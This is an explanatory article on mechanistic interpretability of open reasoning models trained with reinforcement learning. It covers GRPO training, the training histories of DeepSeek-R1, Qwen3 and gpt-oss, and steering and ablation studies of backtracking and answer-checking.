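# Mechanistic study of open reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning

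## Open reasoning models and the tools used to study them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. On a math contest problem, it may write thousands of words in which it tries a method, drops it, tries another and checks the result. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, was released in September 2024 as a closed model, which outsiders could use only through the company's service. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 as an open model, with weights that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen team and later OpenAI also released open reasoning models.

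Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while it reasons, change some of them, and observe how the text changes. This is mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines as the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) groups the work on reasoning models into training dynamics, reasoning mechanisms and unintended behaviours. In all three areas, a finding about a model is hard to interpret without knowing how its developers trained it.

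### One step of reinforcement learning

Training starts from a base model, which has been pretrained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to chat or reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

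Take the problem of finding the remainder when one divides 7^100 by 5. The right answer is 1. The model writes 16 complete attempts, the number DeepSeek used, and because it samples its words at random the attempts differ. A program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose four of the 16 are right. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the group:

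A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Two brakes keep the adjustment small. Let ρ_i be the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The attempt contributes this much to the quantity that training maximises:

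min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

With ε at 0.2, a correct attempt that has become 1.1 times as probable contributes 1.1 × 1.73 = 1.90. At 1.2 times it contributes 2.08, and any further rise adds nothing. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so the limit applied only once an attempt had become 11 times as probable. A penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model also limits how much the model changes. Each full step covered 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

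Under this formula, if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore pick problems that the model solves some of the time. Every word of an attempt shares the same advantage, so a correct attempt that contains a pointless detour makes the detour more probable too.

R1-Zero's reward has no term for checking or backtracking, but Guo and colleagues counted five to seven times as many reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became frequent only after about step 8,000. The reward can explain why a useful habit spreads, but not which components of the network produce it or whether the base model already had them.

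### Training histories of the open models

**DeepSeek-R1-Zero** is the simplest case. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, with no supervised training on worked examples. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the proper tags.

Even V3-Base may have seen reasoning text before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues found that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a control, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that predates o1. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a gain without such exposure, but how much the exposure helped V3-Base remains unknown.

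For **DeepSeek-R1**, the developers started again from V3-Base because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. They began with a "cold start", which was supervised training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then ran a first round of reinforcement learning. They sampled reasoning from the resulting model, kept the correct and legible attempts, and added other material to make about 800,000 examples. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of V3-Base on these examples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps.

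The AIME scores after the four stages were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. In the third stage, supervised training on the output of an RL-trained model brought a fresh copy of the base model almost to the final score. R1 is therefore a product of both reinforcement learning and imitation, and comparing its weights with those of V3-Base mixes the effects of the two.

The **R1-Distill** models are Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the same 800,000 examples. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to them.

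The Qwen team released **QwQ-32B** in March 2025. Qwen describes starting from a cold-start checkpoint and then applying reinforcement learning based on outcomes. According to *Compact Reasoning*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the starting model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning used mathematics and code, with one program to check the answers and another to run the code. Alibaba Cloud reports that the finished model also follows instructions better and matches human preferences more closely.

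**Qwen3** comprises two families of models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four training stages for the flagship models, such as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The first stage, a cold start, trained them to imitate reasoning written by another model, QwQ-32B. The second applied GRPO to only 3,995 problems and raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's AIME score from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 steps. The third used supervised training to teach the models to answer with or without a chain of thought, and the fourth used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task.

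The smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the 30B-A3B model did not go through this process. They were first trained to imitate text from larger Qwen3 models. They then generated their own text and were trained to bring their next-word probabilities closer to those of a larger model, Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. This second phase resembles reinforcement learning in that the small model trains on its own attempts, but it uses no reward and no program to check the answers.

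**Open-Reasoner-Zero** (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the R1-Zero experiment and releases the weights, code and training data. It applies reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models, using an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network predicts the reward from each point in the text. With the paper's settings, a word's advantage is the final reward minus that prediction, so different words in one attempt can receive different credit. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format.

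They saw steady gains in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had failed. The choice of base model probably matters, since DeepSeek's later run on Qwen2-Math-7B worked.

**gpt-oss** is OpenAI's pair of open models, with about 117 and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it trained them with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for its closed model o3. It also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data and taught refusals by deliberative alignment, a method in which the model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI released only the finished models, so outsiders cannot compare their weights with those of the base models.

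By July 2026 developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe training Ring-2.5-1T-Zero in three rounds. After the first round the chains of thought were long and repetitive, so the developers collected the shortest correct ones, had the model cut what it judged redundant, and trained the original base model on the shortened chains. The next two rounds started from that newly trained model. R1 was also made by training a fresh copy of its base model to imitate the reasoning of an RL-trained version, but the developers of Ring-2.5-1T-Zero used no human-annotated data. Tang and colleagues report that the model began checking its own work without being directly rewarded for it.

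| Model | Starting model | Supervised stage | Reinforcement learning | Documented safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | GRPO, rewards for answer and format | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Cold start; later about 800,000 examples on a fresh copy of the base | GRPO, two rounds | Safety reward model in the last round |
| R1-Distill, 1.5B to 70B | Qwen2.5-Math, Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, Llama-3.3-Instruct | The same 800,000 examples | None | No stage of its own |
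| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Cold start | Two rounds, the first on mathematics and code | Preference alignment reported |
| Qwen3-32B and 235B-A22B | Qwen3 base models | Cold start from QwQ-32B; later a mix of reasoning and direct answers | GRPO on 3,995 problems; general round | Preference alignment; no separate safety stage |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B and 30B-A3B | Qwen3 base models | Imitation of larger Qwen3 models | None | No stage of its own |
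| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base models | None | PPO, reward for answer only | None |
| gpt-oss-20b and 120b | OpenAI's own pretrained models | Not stated | Similar to o3's | Deliberative alignment; filtered pretraining data |

DeepSeek's safety reward model scored R1's chain of thought as well as its answer, while the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary. Safety training therefore directly influenced the reasoning that researchers later read for signs of harmful intent.

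The small R1-Distill and Qwen3 models are convenient for a laboratory because they run on modest hardware, but they had no reinforcement learning of their own. If a researcher finds a mechanism for backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, that mechanism came from pretraining or from imitation. It may well exist in R1 too, but that needs a separate test. The two kinds of training give measurably different results. At 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's distilled model scored 72.6% on the AIME, while its RL-trained model scored 47.0%. R1-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero are the cleanest subjects for studying what reinforcement learning itself changes, because each was trained from a public base model with reinforcement learning alone.

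### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In gpt-oss-20b this vector has 2,880 numbers. It begins as a representation of the token itself, and each of the model's 24 layers reads it and adds something to it. Two kinds of component do the adding: attention heads, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). If h₀ is the starting vector, then after layer ℓ the stream is

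h_ℓ = h₀ + the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs up to layer ℓ

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, as Barez and colleagues point out, a researcher can split a computation into the contributions of single components. (The equation leaves out some rescaling between layers.)

MLPs work on one token at a time, while attention heads move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from those with the most weight. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such head in a model that counts through a loop. While the model writes "Step 5", the head attends to "Step 4" and carries the count forward.

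The remaining tools are easiest to see in a toy model whose residual stream has three numbers. Suppose a researcher records the stream at one layer, at the start of six sentences. In three of them the model begins to check its work, and the vectors are (3, 1, 0), (5, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 1). In the other three it carries on calculating, and they are (1, 1, 0), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 2). The averages of the two groups are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). Subtracting one from the other gives a *direction*:

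v = mean(h when checking) − mean(h when carrying on) = (3, −1, 0)

This is the difference-of-means recipe, one of the simplest ways to find a direction associated with a behaviour. Its weakness is that v reflects everything that differs between the groups. If all the checking sentences begin with "Wait" and none of the others do, v may represent that word and have little to do with checking. Careful studies therefore match the groups in topic, length and wording.

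**Steering** means adding a multiple of v to the stream while the model runs. Adding v once to (1, 2, 1) gives (4, 1, 1), the average state at the start of a check. The researcher then sees whether the model checks its work more often.

**Ablation** takes something away. To ablate a direction, one removes the part of the stream that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

For h = (4, 1, 1), the fraction is 11/10 and h′ is (0.7, 2.1, 1), which has no component along v. Researchers can also ablate an attention head by setting its output to zero or to its average.

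A **probe** is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum with a threshold, that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from the activations without changing the model. In the toy model, multiplying each vector by v entry by entry and adding the results gives 8, 14 and 11 for the checking sentences and 2, 0 and 1 for the rest, so a threshold of 6 separates the two groups. With only six examples and three numbers, this proves very little. A serious test uses sentences the probe was not trained on.

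All of these methods need a researcher to name the behaviour first, but a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) does not. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. In the toy case, it might rewrite (4, 1, 1) as (3, −1, 0) + (1, 2, 1), with all other features at zero. A person or another model then looks at the texts in which each feature is active and labels it, say "checking" for the first and "calculation" for the second. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing activations accurately with few active features. This does not guarantee that the model itself computes with these features, or that their labels are right.

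The methods also support different kinds of claim. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it. Showing a cause requires intervening, by steering or by ablation, and even then the inference has limits. Steering shows that a push along v *can* produce the behaviour, though the model may ordinarily produce it by another route. A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb the text, so a sound experiment also tries random vectors of the same length. Ablation tests whether the model needs the component, but a null result is ambiguous because other components sometimes make up for the loss.

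Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls a behaviour may be only one of several structures that produce it, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

### From a single token to a long text

Researchers developed most of these methods to analyse a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, but a chain of thought takes thousands of forward passes in sequence. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together account for some behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one specific token.

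The volume of activation data is one obstacle. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. With 24 layers and 2,880 residual-stream values per layer for each token, one attempt at one problem produces about 1.4 billion values.

A deeper difficulty is that the model computes partly through the text it writes. A single pass can perform only as many sequential steps as the model has layers. By writing down an intermediate result, the model can start its next pass from that result, so the written steps serve as external memory, as Pan and colleagues put it. The cause of a wrong answer may then be an error 5,000 tokens earlier that every later pass used. The activations at the final token would show the wrong answer but not the error that caused it.

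Chance also affects what the model writes, because each token is drawn at random according to the probabilities the model produces. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.2, the same activations lead to a check in about one in five rollouts (complete continuations sampled from the model). Once two rollouts differ by a word, they soon contain different sentences, so token 5,000 in one no longer corresponds to token 5,000 in the other.

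A researcher who wants to know whether an intervention changed the final answer must therefore compare many rollouts with the intervention to many without it. Suppose steering raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 30%, with 100 rollouts on each side. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. At gpt-oss-20b's usual length, these 200 rollouts on a single problem would total four million tokens.

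## Steering a model to backtrack

Backtracking means dropping one line of reasoning and going back to try another. Asked for the remainder when one divides 7^100 by 5, a reasoning model might write (the example is invented):

> I can work out the powers of 7 one by one: 7, 49, 343, 2401. These numbers will get enormous. Wait, I only need the remainders. 7 leaves 2, so I can use powers of 2 instead. They leave 2, 4, 3, 1 and then repeat. 100 is a multiple of 4, so the remainder is 1.

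The model starts to backtrack at "Wait". Its earlier steps were correct, but its method was too slow. Models also backtrack after making an error or finishing an answer. Researchers define backtracking differently, and some include rechecks that change nothing.

### Finding a direction for backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for directions behind backtracking and other habits in three distilled models, the R1-Distill models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 500 tasks, collected chains of thought, and had GPT-4o split the text into passages and give each one of six labels: initialising, deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, estimating uncertainty or backtracking. In one chain about a riddle, GPT-4o labelled "That might be a stretch,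 though" as uncertainty and a sentence that began "Wait, perhaps" as backtracking.

They computed the vectors with a variant of the difference-of-means recipe. For each behaviour and each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They then stretched or shrank each vector to the length of the average activation, so adding it once is a large push. To choose a layer, they estimated how much the vector would change the model's next-token probabilities if added there. They skipped early layers in which the vectors mostly resembled particular tokens. For backtracking this led to layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. (Researchers can also train a steering vector by reinforcement learning, as in *Small Vectors, Big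 Effects* (2025), which belongs to a later section.)

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of text that backtracked, and subtracting it reduced that share. The uncertainty vector had the same kind of effect on expressions of doubt. The two vectors point in partly similar directions, which makes sense if models often express doubt before they backtrack. Steering along one vector therefore also steers partly along the other.

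Venhoff and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or labelled one that was not there. Because they used GPT-4o's labels both to compute the steering vectors and to evaluate the results, consistent errors in labelling backtracking would affect both. They also left open whether the result holds for RL-trained models such as QwQ.

### A direction the base model already has

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek made it from. They took their steering vector from a point in the text before the backtracking. A vector averaged over the backtracking passages themselves might represent little more than the word "Wait".

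The distilled model wrote chains of thought for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. The researchers then ran both the distilled model and the base model over these texts and recorded the residual stream at layer 10 of 32. They averaged the activations over the tokens 13 to 8 places before each backtrack, usually at the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the overall average. This gave them one vector for each model. Vectors from this window steered better than vectors from the backtrack itself, and layer 10 was about the best layer.

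Next they added each vector to each model as it generated text, and counted the words "wait" and "hmm". In the distilled model, both vectors made these words much more frequent, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither vector had this effect in the base model.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always score close to 0. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that tends to come before a change of course, and that reasoning training connected this representation to backtracking. The similarity alone is weak evidence, because the distilled model started from the base model's weights and both read the same text. The steering result is stronger evidence, because a vector computed without activations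 from the distilled model still controls its behaviour.

To test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, the researchers tried five other interventions: adding the average activation, adding random noise, amplifying the existing activations, and adding vectors for deduction and for initialising. The backtracking vector clearly produced more instances of "Wait" than any of them.

They also tested whether the vector directly promotes the word "Wait". At the end of each pass, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that gives every token a score. Multiplying a steering vector by the same matrix shows which tokens the vector directly promotes, a technique called the logit lens. The layer-10 vector from the base model did not significantly promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did promote such words, but they steered less well. Because the experiment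 counted "Wait", the layer-10 vector must still raise that word's probability, but it does so through further computation in later layers.

Counting words is also an imperfect way to measure backtracking. GPT-4o agreed that a sentence with "wait" was a backtrack in 63% of cases without steering, but in only 48% at the highest steering strength in this comparison. The researchers accepted a higher share, about 83%, when they read the sentences picked out by word counting themselves. Still, some of the extra "Waits" under strong steering probably introduce no real change of approach.

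### What can cause a backtrack and what usually does

Ward and colleagues found that this direction was active almost everywhere in ordinary, unsteered text, not just before backtracks. It predicted backtracking poorly, since some backtracks came without it and it was often active when no backtrack followed. This suggests that the direction is not the model's normal switch for backtracking.

Random noise also raised the frequency of "Wait", though by less than the vector did, and the text stayed coherent. The distilled model may tend to backtrack whenever its activations are unusual. If so, part of the vector's effect comes from disturbing the activations rather than from what the vector represents. The researchers left this question for later work.

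A vector can cause a behaviour without being what normally causes it. Suppose a model backtracks whenever the sum of three internal signals, a + b + c, exceeds 6. In ordinary text, a stays between 0 and 1, while b and c range from 0 to 5, so nearly every natural backtrack depends on b and c. A researcher who adds 7 to a will still make the model backtrack every time, and may conclude that a is what normally triggers backtracking. Adding 1 to a would seldom have any effect. Ward and colleagues similarly found that their vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, and they suspect that it is one of several signals the model combines. In a post about the work, they say they do not know what concept the vector represents. They tested whether it was uncertainty, but the result was unclear.

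Work on other behaviours supports the same caution. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports steering vectors much larger than the natural changes in a model's activations. The experiments used a Llama and a Qwen model on simple word tasks, not on long reasoning. In the Qwen model, three comparison vectors worked at least as well as the intended one, although a random vector of the same length did much worse. A random control alone would have missed this problem, which supports Ward and colleagues' choice to also test deduction and initialising vectors.

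The best direction for detecting a behaviour may also differ from the best one for changing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a 2023 experiment on truthfulness in which the direction learned by a trained classifier steered the model less well than the difference of means. Ward and colleagues' vector could therefore still be useful for steering even though it predicts backtracking poorly, but the poor prediction is evidence against treating it as the mechanism of backtracking.

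### Steering models that had reinforcement learning

Few results of this kind exist for RL-trained models, and there appear to be none for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Researchers have steered DeepSeek-R1 itself with SAE features, as a later section describes. Two studies used difference-of-means directions on models with 32 billion parameters.

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, with two distilled models. They split each chain of thought at the blank lines and labeled a step "reflection" if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check", so their category includes checking without backtracking. They derived a direction from these labels and added or subtracted it only at the first token of each step, because steering at every token degraded the text.

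On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, subtracting the direction at the highest strength shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning by 20.9% and lowered its accuracy from 93.06% to 92.72%. The same intervention lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 3.8 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The difference cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning, because QwQ-32B is also the largest of the three, and Yan and colleagues found in a separate comparison of distilled models that the loss of reflection affected larger models less.

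*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies two RL-trained models, Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3 32B Think, and one distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It focuses on the moments when a model has just proposed an answer and can either stop or continue. A word such as "Wait" or "But" came next at least half the time after a proposal in the middle of the reasoning, compared with about 2% of the time or less after the last proposal.

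They computed two directions. The "commitment" direction is the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. For the "confidence" direction, they appended a sentence to each proposal prompting the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then took the difference between proposals with high and low ratings. In Qwen3-32B, subtracting the confidence direction at a single token raised the probability of a backtracking word by 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22. For the commitment direction, which they built from backtracking itself, the corresponding changes were 40 and 24 points. Results in the other two models were comparable.

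Yet the two directions are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the layers that mattered. Steering along at least two quite different directions can therefore start or stop a backtrack, so success with one is little evidence of which the model ordinarily relies on. The effect was also mainly one-way, since steering along the commitment direction barely changed the confidence ratings.

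Cheng and colleagues then measured activity along the confidence direction without steering. In both RL-trained models, activity at a proposal correlated with whether the model then stopped (0.64 in Qwen3-32B and 0.49 in Olmo). In the distilled model the correlation was zero, even though steering worked there too. Reinforcement learning may tie stopping more closely to confidence, but comparison with a single distilled model isn't enough to establish this.

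### How much backtracking helps

Yan and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B's chains of thought with more reflection reached the right answer less often, but this doesn't show whether reflection helps, because hard problems cause both more reflection and lower accuracy. Steering avoids this confound by changing the amount of reflection on the same problems. When they added the direction instead of subtracting it, QwQ-32B wrote 33% more on MATH-500 and its accuracy rose by 0.02 points.

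Much of what a model writes after its first answer only confirms that answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, including gpt-oss-20b and an updated DeepSeek-R1, and four were distilled. More than 90% of the reflections that followed a candidate answer left it unchanged or just restated that it was correct. These reflections took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Finding out whether the model's internal estimate of the answer changes during these reflections would require probes. Backtracking may matter more before the first answer, as in the invented trace above, but these figures exclude it.

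Kang and colleagues studied the effect of backtracking in the training data. They trained two ordinary chat models to imitate chains of thought cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal for each cutoff. With chains from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on one. Almost all of the gain came from a better first answer, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.

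Puzzles allow tighter control, since a program can generate the search. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on Sudoku and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One kind of model learned to imitate a full search, including dead ends. The other kind learned only from correct solutions, and at test time it made many separate attempts and succeeded if any was right. With equal computing power, the backtracking models did worse on Countdown and better on Sudoku. On Countdown they had copied the inefficient search in their training data, whereas the other models found shorter routes. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then improved the backtracking models consistently, while the other kind got better at single attempts but gained less from making many. The comparison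 favours repeated attempts where answers are easy to check, as they are in both games.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of backtracks directly. They trained small chat models first with supervised learning on artificial solutions with a fixed number of wrong turns, then with reinforcement learning. Their third task, Arc-1D, requires finding the rule that transforms a row of numbers. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

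| Task and model | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D, Llama3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
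| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues interpret this as a rule that harder problems call for more backtracking. The evidence is strong for Countdown, where one backtrack was best for all three models and for a newer one, Qwen3.5-2B. Longer training text doesn't explain the result, because examples with three backtracks were about as long as those with one but worked far worse. The Sudoku results are less consistent. The smallest Qwen model scored zero with one backtrack and with ten, which looks more like unstable training than a smooth relation with difficulty. Three puzzles are also limited evidence for a general rule, although one backtrack beat none in a small trial on ordinary mathematics problems (25.7% against 20.8%).

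In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove a result about a simplified case that might explain why reinforcement learning teaches backtracking when imitation of good solutions does not. Their model moves through a maze that begins at a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K links, each link offers L parallel paths, and the target is at the end of one branch. After pretraining, the model picks at random among the available paths.

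A model trained to imitate shortest routes learns always to go forward. Those routes never include a retreat, so the model still picks at random on its way back from a dead end. With L = 5, each time it gets back across a link, it faces five paths that lead forward again and one that continues the retreat. If it takes one of the five, it goes all the way back to the dead end, as it was trained to do. The expected search time therefore grows in proportion to W × L^K. Reinforcement learning makes the model try wrong branches and penalises the steps it wastes there, so it learns to keep retreating until it reaches the fork. The expected time then grows only in proportion to W × K. In a simulation with W = K = 15 and L = 5, the model trained with reinforcement learning needed about 900 steps on average, whereas L^K alone is about 30 billion.

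The proof depends on strong assumptions. The model chooses each step using only its current position and direction, not the target's identity. Pretraining has taught it the maze perfectly. The training updates follow only the sign of the gradient, and the reward includes a penalty for length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward had no such penalty, though Wei and Kim expect a cap on length to have a similar effect. Perhaps most important, a dead end in the maze has only one exit, so the model never has to recognise that it has gone wrong, which is often the hard part in mathematics.

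Wei and Kim also prove that a fresh copy of the pretrained model can learn to backtrack efficiently by imitating the RL-trained model's routes, including its wrong turns. In their setting, then, imitation fails only when the examples contain no backtracking. This is consistent with the R1-Distill models, which learned to backtrack by imitation alone.

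## How small models trained with reinforcement learning check their answers

Because the word "Wait" in a model's output doesn't reliably show that the model is checking its answer, some researchers train their own small model on a puzzle where every attempt ends with a simple comparison. They then know at which token the model has to judge the attempt, and they can check that judgment with a few lines of code. They also have the base model, so they can look for the same component before and after training.

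The usual puzzle is Countdown. Suppose the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28. One solution is 40 / 20 × 14. The model has to do some search to find it, but only needs to compare the result with the target in the prompt to check it.

A model can stop writing out its checks as training continues. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown by reinforcement learning. At first the model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it tried one combination after another without comment until one worked. It was presumably still checking, since it stopped at the right answer, but researchers could no longer use its remarks to locate the check.

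### From a matching number to "this works"

In 2025 a research team trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Countdown with the R1-Zero recipe of reinforcement learning alone. The output collapsed into one rigid format, with a verdict in brackets after every attempt. On the puzzle above, the reasoning would look like this (the example is invented, the format is the model's):

> 40 − 20 + 14 = 20 + 14 = 34 (not 28)
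>
> 40 / 20 × 14 = 2 × 14 = 28 (this works)

The model's verdict comes just after the opening bracket, where the next word is either "not" or "this", so the researchers could align hundreds of attempts at the same point.

The team began at the output end. A linear probe on the residual stream could separate correct attempts from incorrect ones. When the team added the probe's direction to layers 24 to 36, the model sometimes accepted a wrong answer. For example, when the target was 46, it reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" This was a side experiment with a few printed examples, and in one of them the model declared a wrong result correct, then kept searching. A later section covers probes for correctness in general reasoning models.

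The probe also helped the researchers find the parts of the network that produce the verdict. Each MLP, or feed-forward block, contains thousands of units, and each unit adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the unit is. The researchers used the probe's direction to pick out units in the second half of the network, then read their vectors with the logit lens. Some vectors promoted words such as "success", and others promoted words such as "incorrect".

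Those units need information about whether the result matches the target, which is many tokens back in the prompt. Only attention heads can carry information that far. The team found 33 heads, out of 576, that put a substantial share of their attention on the target number when the model reached a solution. Such a head can compare the result with the target if it attends to earlier copies of the number just written. The prompt contains a copy when the result is 28 but not when it is 34.

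To test this, the researchers took 300 puzzles that the model had solved and correctly marked as solved, and switched off the heads whenever the model was due to give a verdict. With all 33 off, checking failed almost every time. The model reached the right number, wrote that it was wrong and carried on searching. The researchers then scored heads by how well their output matched the input of the "success" units. Switching off the three heads selected by this score, all in layer 17, was enough to disable checking. It also cut the activity of most of the "success" units to around zero or below. The researchers also switched off random sets of 3 and 33 heads for comparison.

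After the model writes "2 × 14 = 28 (", attention heads in layer 17 detect the matching 28 in the prompt. Later units turn that signal into something like "success", and the model writes "this works".

Switching off the feed-forward units had only a partial effect. On correct attempts, it left the model almost undecided, with "this" at 0.51 and "not" at 0.49. Oddly, the model failed more often when the researchers switched off the "incorrect" units along with the "success" units. They attribute this to idle units in this network having a slightly negative value rather than zero. An idle "incorrect" unit therefore subtracts a little of its vector, and the reverse of "incorrect" is often close to "success". Switching off both groups removes this extra push towards acceptance.

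### What the three heads do and don't explain

The number three depends on how the researchers ranked the heads. To disable checking, they had to remove eight heads when they ranked them by attention to the target and 17 when they ranked them by similarity to the probe. Only head 14 in layer 17 appears in every set they list. It is a good candidate for an important part, but the other heads seem partly interchangeable, and the researchers do not claim to have found the whole circuit.

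The check also covers less than the word "verification" suggests. In one of the team's printed traces, the model had to reach 46 using the numbers 3, 87 and 38. Its first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, was correct, but it miscalculated the result as 113. It then correctly judged that 113 didn't match 46 and rejected the solution without rechecking the arithmetic.

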